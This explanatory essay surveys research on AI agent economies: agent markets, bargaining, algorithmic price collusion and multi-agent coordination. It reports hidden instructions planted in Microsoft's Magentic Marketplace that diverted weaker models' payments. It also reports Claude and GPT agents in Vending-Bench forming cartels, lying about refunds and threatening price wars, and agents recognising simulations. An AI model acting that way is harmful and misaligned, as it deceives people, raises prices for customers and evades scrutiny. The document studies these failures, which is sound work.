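The planner earns money without receiving the reward itself, because its plan made the problem worth taking on for the executor. A wrong answer hurts only the verifier at first. Over many tasks, the consequences also reach agents earlier in the chain, because a verifier that keeps accepting bad work goes bankrupt, and an executor that does bad work then has trouble finding a buyer.

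Agents also pay rent, so an idle agent eventually goes bankrupt too. Bankrupt agents are replaced by new ones, some with variations on the richest agent's prompts and others with corrected versions of prompts that failed. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest rival in the first auction it enters, which guarantees it one chance to act, and its bid never changes afterward. Agents that pay more than their turn is worth go bankrupt. Agents that pay less make a profit, and their descendants outbid them, so bids rise toward the value of acting.

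The incentives in this economy work by changing which agents survive, so no agent has to want money or decide what to charge. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids and tying bids to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Eric Baum, who built an economy of much simpler programs in the 1990s, had found that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

The results are promising but uneven. On a set of mathematics problems, agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to short answers, started at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent. But the economy averaged 43.9% across runs, so a user who trained it once would probably have been better off with the single agent. On financial research, where each agent could use only one of four tools, the economy averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single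 agent with all four.

Removing parts of the system showed which of them mattered in the financial task:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Full system** | 52.5% |
| **Without auctions** | 48.0% |
| **Without variations on successful agents** | 33.5% |
| **Without corrected versions of failed agents** | 26.0% |

Replacing agents contributed far more than the auctions did. This is weak evidence that prices coordinate the agents, but stronger evidence that a market is a good way to decide which agents to keep and which to rewrite. After training, Qi and colleagues switched off the payments and used the bids only to choose which agent acts.

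Specialisation survived the addition of a generalist with access to every tool. Copies of the generalist multiplied briefly, but their number soon fell back to one, while specialists in particular tools kept spreading. However, all of these agents had the same owner and worked toward the same goal, so it didn't matter to anyone which of them accumulated wealth.

### Agents that trade for people

When agents have different principals, it matters who profits. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

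The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version was real, an all-Opus one, and the participants did not know which until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

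People with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

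The extra deals may have created value by moving things to people who wanted them more. The better prices only shifted money between buyers and sellers. The people on the losing side didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

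Telling an agent to bargain aggressively helped less than using a stronger model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it paid no less. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the experiment was probably friendlier than most trade between agents would be. Even in this setting, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one they already had.

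*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studied a less friendly market, using invented customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating. It searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer values a suitable order at twice its average price and an unsuitable one at nothing. If a meal usually costs $11, a suitable order is worth $22, so buying it for $10 gains the customer $12. Paying $10 to a restaurant with no outdoor seating loses the customer the full $10.

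When a perfect search gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with an ordinary search, but the stronger models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dish and ignored the seating.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini contacted all of them, but that did not help customers.

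The agents' haste is a likely reason. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but a long list includes many unsuitable businesses, and some of them answer quickly. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from better food or lower prices. This harms customers and any business that takes longer to make a better offer.

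Dishonest sellers also profited from some buyers. Bansal and colleagues gave certain businesses fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more patient and harder to fool. But people can bring any agent to a market, and dishonest sellers can look for the weakest ones.

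The market was also static, so customers could not learn to avoid a business that had cheated them. Reputation might have prevented some of the fraud. It would do less to prevent hasty purchases, because a buyer that never compares offers does not find out that it missed a better one.

### Permeability

The same failure does more damage in some markets than in others. When a customer's agent wasted money in the Microsoft simulation, the loss was only simulated, but when a Claude agent bought a second snowboard, someone ended up with a real snowboard. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term permeability for how much an agent market and the human economy outside it affect each other.

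Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether they are permeable to the human economy or largely sealed off from it, and by whether people designed them or they emerged because many people adopted agents. They think current trends lead to a permeable economy that nobody designed, which amounts to AI agents taking part in the human economy.

Their main worry is contagion. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices collapsed faster than people could react. A similar collapse among purchasing agents could disrupt real supplies. One way to limit the damage would be to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash in the agents' currency would have less effect on people's savings.

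A completely sealed market would be useless because its products could never reach anyone. Designers therefore have to choose what may enter or leave the market, how fast and with whose approval. Economy of Minds is fairly well sealed, since its money is worthless elsewhere and only finished work comes out.

No single company can set the permeability of the whole agent economy. Suppose every firm would be safer if all of them required human approval for their purchasing agents' large orders. Each firm could still gain by letting its own agent buy first without waiting. The firms would then face a social dilemma over the rules of the market. Tomašev and colleagues expect such coordination problems to make a deliberately sealed economy difficult to achieve.

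### What enforcement costs

A contract in the standard game raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. If drafting, monitoring and enforcing it costs each player more than 1, both are better off without it. Many dealings between agents may be worth only a few cents, which leaves little to spend on enforcement. If the authority misses some defections, the agreed payment for defecting must be larger to deter them.

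An authority must also know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats this as a central problem and tests contracts that agents write themselves, ranging from formal terms to ordinary language. Formal terms are easier to check, but the agents have to foresee every case. Ordinary language covers more cases but leaves more room for dispute.

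The employees in Anthropic's market hardly needed enforcement because they would see one another at work the next day, but strangers would need it. One Claude agent in that market falsely told another that it had just moved into a new home. If an agent invented a detail about a bike's condition, the buyer would want to know who was liable, and Anthropic notes that legal frameworks for such transactions don't yet exist.

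Tomašev and colleagues suggest building some of the missing institutions into the market. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a digitally signed record of its completed sales, which buyers could check. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, or even ban trade with unregistered agents. Because the agents would act too quickly for people to follow, other AI agents would have to do much of the monitoring. These measures cost money, and somebody has to supervise the monitoring agents. The contract net could work without such safeguards only because its nodes had no reason to lie.

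### Unequal bargaining

A contract can make both sides better off and still give one of them nearly all the gain. If two players have 4 points to divide when they cooperate, and each would get 1 without a deal, one player could rationally accept 1.1 and leave its partner 2.9, as long as the contract penalized defection heavily enough.

The models' individual scores under contracts show signs of this. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale from universal defection to universal cooperation. Any score above 1 exceeds the payoff from full cooperation, so it must come at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice" in these games, averaged only 0.56, though with a wide margin of error. Agents that negotiated their own terms in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* also performed poorly when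 the two sides' positions were unequal.

Competition can protect the weaker party, who can take their business elsewhere, but only if they know they are losing. Someone whose agent regularly overpays by $2.45 has no reason to replace it if they consider every deal fair. Faster negotiation would make the problem worse, because small losses would recur in thousands of deals.

Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of justice. Every user's agent would start with the same amount of virtual currency and bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The result would count as fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. In one example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. The agent whose user cares less gives way and receives payment, which it can spend on something that matters more to that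 user.

Equal budgets do not produce equal bargaining ability, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Every agent in Anthropic's market had the same $100, and the Opus agents still did better. An auction with public prices would probably leave less room for haggling than private negotiation did, but a stronger agent could still be better at choosing what to bid for. Giving everyone an equally capable agent would address the cause more directly, but people who can afford better agents would have to agree to it.

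### People outside the deal

Even a perfectly enforced contract between equals may harm other people. Suppose the two bakeries' agents agree to share a delivery van that comes at 4 a.m. Each bakery gains 1, and a neighbour who wakes up every night loses 3. Both bakeries sign, although the three parties together lose 1. Tewolde and colleagues' tests would score this as successful cooperation, because the scores cover only the players. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

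The economist Ronald Coase observed that people can sometimes solve such problems by bargaining. The neighbour could offer the bakeries 2.5 to cancel the van. The bakeries would gain 0.5 more than from the van, and the neighbour would lose 2.5 instead of 3. AI agents could make bargains like this much more common by making negotiation easier. But unless the law gave the neighbour the right to refuse the van, they would be paying for a quiet night that they used to have for free.

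The neighbour also needs to know about the agreement and have someone to negotiate for them. Tomašev and colleagues note that market mechanisms take account only of participants, so people who have no agent, or do not want one, would need some other protection.

Bargaining becomes even harder when a deal harms many people slightly. If the van wakes three hundred neighbours, each would benefit if someone paid to stop it, but would prefer that the others pay. The neighbours then face a public goods game among themselves, while the two bakeries only need to agree with each other.

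## When agents fix prices

Competing sellers also face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn more if nobody does. When they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

Suppose several mills can each produce flour for $3 a bag, and the two bakeries together want 110 − 10p bags a week at a price of p dollars. If the mills undercut one another until the price falls to $3, the bakeries buy 80 bags. The mills would earn the most in total by charging $7, at which they sell 40 bags and make a profit of $160. The bakeries would then be $240 a week worse off than at $3. They would pay the mills $160 more for the 40 bags they still buy. They would also lose $80, which no one gains, by going without another 40 bags that were worth an average of $5 each to them and would have cost $3.

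### How many sellers can hold a high price

If n mills charge $7 and share the market equally, each makes 160/n dollars a week. A mill that drops to $6.99 takes all the customers and makes almost $160. Suppose the other mills then play grim trigger and sell at cost from the next week on, so that nobody makes a profit again. The undercutter has gained the other mills' n − 1 shares once, and it loses its own share in every later week. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if the mills expect at least n − 1 more rounds on average. If d is the probability of another round, the condition is

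d / (1 − d) ≥ n − 1, or equivalently d ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Further rounds they must expect | Lowest d that sustains the high price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.875 |

The number d can also stand for patience. A seller that values a dollar next week at 90 cents today has a d of 0.9, even if the market is certain to last. Most real firms would meet the formula's requirement. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar next week is worth about 99.8 cents today, which is enough for more than 500 sellers. The formula leaves out two harder problems, settling on one price and noticing when somebody cheats, and both get worse as the group grows.

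In explicit collusion, sellers solve the first problem by talking and agreeing on a price. In tacit collusion, they have no agreement, and each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs. The formula is the same for both because it doesn't depend on a promise, but competition law treats the two very differently.

### Tacit collusion by software

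Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn tacit collusion by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. After long training, they kept prices above the competitive level and answered a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. The training was slow and costly, and competitors could exploit the trained programs, so firms had good reasons not to use them.

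Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate and were not told that the competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

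Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One prompt included a note that a lower price usually sells more. The other simply repeated the importance of profit, and it led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a single firm that owned both sellers. Some prices were even higher than such a firm would charge. A cartel that correctly calculated its most profitable prices would not set them that high, so the agents probably kept prices high partly because of a general reluctance to cut them.

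The agents' notes also suggest that they were worried about price wars. Of the more than 88,000 sentences in the notes, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and let the game continue. The agent then charged substantially more. Because so few sentences mentioned price wars, fear of them is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the high prices, but it is one of the few causes in this field that anyone has tested directly. The high prices persisted with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

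Sellers can avoid competing without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of each product to sell and divided the market between themselves.

Larger groups have more trouble keeping prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told them how far ahead to look. Two patient agents settled about 22% above the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones priced competitively. The figure was 36% with three patient agents, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Larger groups also took longer to settle, which suggests that finding a common price was at least part of the difficulty.

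### What changes when the agents can talk

Colluding is much easier when agents can message each other privately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each try to maximise their own profit and all pay the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

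When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence, because competing sellers of identical goods would also end up at the same price, though it would be close to 10. The size of the markup would show whether the agents colluded, but Anthropic's post does not give it. The evidence is stronger in the version with messages, because the agents wrote their agreement down.

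Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to cooperate and to cheat. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The agents can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know they are competing against other AI agents but not which models.

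In a July 2026 round, three agents were each paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks to resell. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so the incentive to undercut was about as large as in the example of the mills. For every three bottles sold, an agent that kept to the agreement and had a third of the market would make 65 cents, while one that undercut the others and took every sale would make $1.92. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. It is impossible to tell from one round how much breaking the agreement contributed to Sol's result.

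### What happened when Anthropic removed some training

Several earlier Claude models had formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic linked some of this misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the company's safety report for that model, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8.

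Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer lied or sought power but still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it agreed with its competitors to raise prices and then charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the cartels and threats disappeared too, which contradicts Andon Labs' findings.

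But Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Training an agent to stand up to dishonest partners seems to have also made it a worse partner. The two releases differ in other ways too, so removing that training may not account for the whole change.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

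Fable 5 readily recognised what it was doing. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It was often aware that no real customers were involved, so it is hard to say how it would behave in a real shop.

### Similar models and obedient ones

The threshold for n sellers shows when a high price can last, but not how strangers would settle on one. Many prices can be equilibria, from cost itself up to the monopoly level. Sellers who cannot talk need to pick the same price, interpret one another's moves the same way and expect the same punishment for cheating. Copies of one model already have much of this in common because they share their training. They may also reason, as in the argument for cooperating with a copy, that a price that seems sensible to one will seem sensible to the others.

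Similarity between agents can also break a cartel. Anthropic's agents chose the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then all defected at the same time. Agents from different developers can collude if they can talk, as they briefly did in the Arena with a price floor of $2.15.

A simpler but partial explanation is that the agents were told to make money and high prices make money. Keppo and colleagues' results partly support this, since agents colluded when told to look far ahead and competed when told to look only at immediate profit. But agents with the same instruction to maximise profit can behave differently. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had this goal, and one refused every cartel while the other proposed them all. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had declined to collude on explicitly ethical grounds.

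The threshold suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Three sellers can then sustain a high price, because they need only a 67% chance, but eight cannot, because they need 87.5%. Eight agents that only pursue their own profit should therefore undercut one another. If eight copies of one model kept the price high anyway, and eight different models did not, that would be good evidence that similarity was sustaining the high price. If both groups kept it high, a habit of avoiding price cuts would be the more likely explanation. The experimenter would need to give every agent the same profit instruction and forbid messages between them.

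### Different models and different market rules

If similarity helps sellers collude, variety might protect buyers. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of variety in markets with two sellers:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient copies** | 22% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **One patient and one short-sighted agent** | 10% |
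| **One agent with more data on past prices than the other** | 7% |
| **A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **A patient language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning** | 2% |

A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Giving the sellers different goals or quite different methods lowered it much more. This fits earlier research, cited by Keppo and colleagues, that found higher margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

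Fish and colleagues, however, found that high prices persisted when firms used different pricing agents, so buying from two developers may not be enough to prevent them. Firms also choose software for their own benefit, so a seller that would earn more by using the same model as its competitor has no reason to pick a different one.

Limiting what sellers know about one another is a more practical rule. The US Justice Department took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, by targeting information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The support is indirect, because they gave one seller less data than the other, while a ban on sharing would restrict both. It is also hard to hide public prices from sellers without hiding them from customers, and Anthropic's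 agents needed only a public board.

A marketplace can make undercutting more rewarding by showing shoppers the cheapest sellers first. Economists designed this remedy for Q-learning programs, and language models might adapt to it differently. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger could also ask whether it would leave the remaining sellers with the same pricing goals.

Firms could tell their agents not to collude, and GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions in Keppo and colleagues' tests. But wording is an unreliable safeguard, because both of Fish and colleagues' prompts looked harmless and still led to high prices. An agent may also treat anything the instructions don't mention as permitted. Before joining its cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it and concluded that the rules did not forbid coordination.

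### Penalties and the missing agreement

A fine deters collusion if its expected cost is higher than the profit from colluding. Each of three mills makes about $53 a week from the high price. If investigators have a 1% chance of catching them in any week, the fine has to exceed about $5,300 per mill, or a hundred weeks of that profit.

Some agents do take penalties into account. In another case, Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs noticed that such refusals seemed to come more from fear of the consequences than from ethics. An agent with that motive will collude when it expects nobody to find out. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily others could detect an offence. Heavy penalties for written agreements could therefore push agents toward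 tacit collusion, which leaves less evidence.

The law is weakest when agents keep prices high without communicating or being told to collude. In the United States, the ban on price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and charging the same high price as a competitor is not an agreement. The messages in Anthropic's game and the Arena would be strong evidence of an agreement if real firms' agents had sent them. Fish and colleagues' agents exchanged no messages, and their owners had asked only for profit. An investigator could read every instruction and find nothing resembling a conspiracy, even while customers paid close to monopoly prices.

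Officials are nonetheless trying to hold firms responsible. A senior Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Another, Daniel Glad, said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology: "'The model did it' is not compliance." These statements put pressure on firms to examine their agents, but they don't make parallel prices count as an agreement. Meanwhile, one large law firm has discouraged transparency by telling clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might interpret the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

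Legislators could instead judge pricing software by its results. High prices in a real market may just reflect high costs or strong demand, but in a test market the costs and the competitive price are known. A regulator could run a firm's agent there against copies of itself and other common agents, then rewind the game and force a price cut to see how the agents react. Investigators cannot do this with human executives. The test would still miss an agent that recognised it as a test, and the Claude models in the Arena often realised that they were in a simulation.

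Airlines including Delta have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so nobody yet knows how often language models raise prices this way outside the laboratory.

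## Shared tasks: division of labour, crowding and sabotage

Work on a shared task can go wrong even when the people in charge want the agents to cooperate and the agents are willing. Suppose a bakery's owner asks three AI agents to organise a wedding order. All three might buy flour and none of them eggs. One might learn that the bride is allergic to nuts and not tell the others. Or the owner might have told one agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and another to buy the best. Greater concern for one another would not prevent these mistakes. The agents also have to divide the work, share what they know and notice when their instructions conflict.

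### Unwilling or unable

A group of agents can fail because of motive, skill or instructions, and each cause calls for a different remedy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated motive from skill with a game. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each task requires a particular set of four. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending a piece doesn't affect the sender's own revenue, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so even the smallest concern weight should make an agent share.

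A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the main thing left to the agent is sending what others need. With automatic replies, it only has to ask and submit. The models completed these percentages of the 204 tasks:

| | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
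|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The last column shows that o3 could ask and submit almost perfectly. It failed because it didn't send others what they needed, although it gained nothing by withholding it. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at getting its own tasks done.

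The model o3-mini is harder to classify. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell sharply when the requests became automatic. It may have received more requests than it could handle, since a model that tended not to share would have refused requests in the ordinary game too.

The remedies fit the diagnosis fairly well. Explicit instructions to ask, send and submit at once roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the mechanics, and a small bonus for each piece sent helped models that were unwilling to cooperate. General ability did not predict the scores, though eight models from 2025 are too few to rule out a connection.

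### Dividing the work

Searching for flaws in software is easy to divide, because an agent can search one file without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt, a computer each and a shared forum. They had to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The table measures their work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes:

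| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws found** | 266 | 21 |
| **Tokens used** | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| **Tokens per flaw** | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

Much of the group's advantage came from where it searched. About half the flaws it found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had to stay. Dividing all 27 million tokens among the flaws inside those directories gives about 200,000 per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there. The group's strength was that its members could choose where to look, build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both is probably the best way to find as many as possible.

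Work is much harder to divide when one agent's part depends on another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups organised their own teams, some had assigned roles, and some had a chief executive. All the games were bad, and the form of organisation made little difference.

Anthropic therefore compared how the groups worked, using two measures. The first was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that a group merged. The second, code sharing, was the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files the agent contributed more to. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because of the weighting, a few small edits to someone else's file raise an agent's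 score only slightly.

Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents and 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared code. Sharing code isn't necessarily better than working in separate files, which is a sensible division of labour if the parts fit together. Every game was bad, so the experiment can't show which approach produces better software.

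Smaller tasks with clear tests are more informative. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents different requests for the same program, as if from separate principals. In some tasks, both requests change the same code. One user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another might want the option of descending order. A single sorting command can do both, but an agent that knows of only one request is likely to write a command that does only one. In other tasks, the agents write separate parts that must work together. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests at these rates:

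| | Requests that change the same code | Requests for parts that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54% | 77% |
| **Two at once, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% |
| **Two at once, aware of each other** | 26% | 60% |
| **Two at once, with messages** | 20% | 63% |
| **Two at once, with messages and each other's requests** | 56% | 83% |

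The agents mostly did their own tasks competently. Two agents worked at the same time on requests involving the same code. In 58% of the cases where they failed, each agent's work passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets.

In the last two rows, the agents that could send messages could have copied their requests into the first message. They would then have had nearly the same information as the agents that started with both requests. They usually discussed the right subjects, but some read messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

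Taking turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost, but it would be too slow with hundreds of agents. Overwriting also rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits. Agents seem to have mistaken the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in older models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. They also examined 50 failures by hand. The most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent failed to take account of what its partner had clearly said it was doing. Broken promises caused another 32%. The broken promises were not defections in the usual sense, because the agent gained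 nothing by them.

### Why copies crowd together

Copies of one model also have trouble dividing work because they tend to make the same choices, although this similarity helped Anthropic's simulated sellers match prices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another.

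Anthropic describes the same thing happening in a practical engineering project. The agents worked well in parallel as long as each had a different failing test to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was one large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of model copies and pairs of people gave the same answer when asked to name, for instance, a city or a letter. When matching earned a reward, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing earned a reward, copies agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies can choose the same obscure answer. They differed more often when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked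 one at random.

Crowding can waste nearly all of a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 per job. This is a social dilemma because sending more requests may help one agent but blocks the system when they all send more. A forum where agents agree on rules might help if the agents are inclined to follow them.

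In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that talked to each other still all defected at once, and their rewards fell sharply. If each copy plans to defect just before it expects the others to, they all defect together and none gains the advantage of defecting first.

More capable models may crowd even more. In the minority game, players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose ordinary players choose side A with a probability of 1/2 + ε, while stronger players notice this and choose side B with probability q. If f is the share of stronger players, the two groups balance when

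f × (2q − 1) = (1 − f) × 2ε, or f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

When ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the balance point is 25%. Below it, side B is less crowded and the stronger players tend to win. Above it, the stronger players crowd side B themselves and lose, unless some of them choose differently.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this in a pilot with eleven players, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because the agents rarely based their choices on it. The pilot was small and its results were noisy, but they suggest that a firm could pay for a better model and lose the benefit once its competitors bought it too.

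Using many agents doesn't average away mistakes that they share. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the average error of N agents has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand agents still have about half the error variance of one.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a floor of about half when seven models made trading decisions. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference, so buying agents from several companies may give little protection. In a simulated market, this similarity was harmless as long as the traders had accurate information, and prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when all the agents read the same false commentary,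 the price error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar problem in traffic, when both groups received the same forecast.

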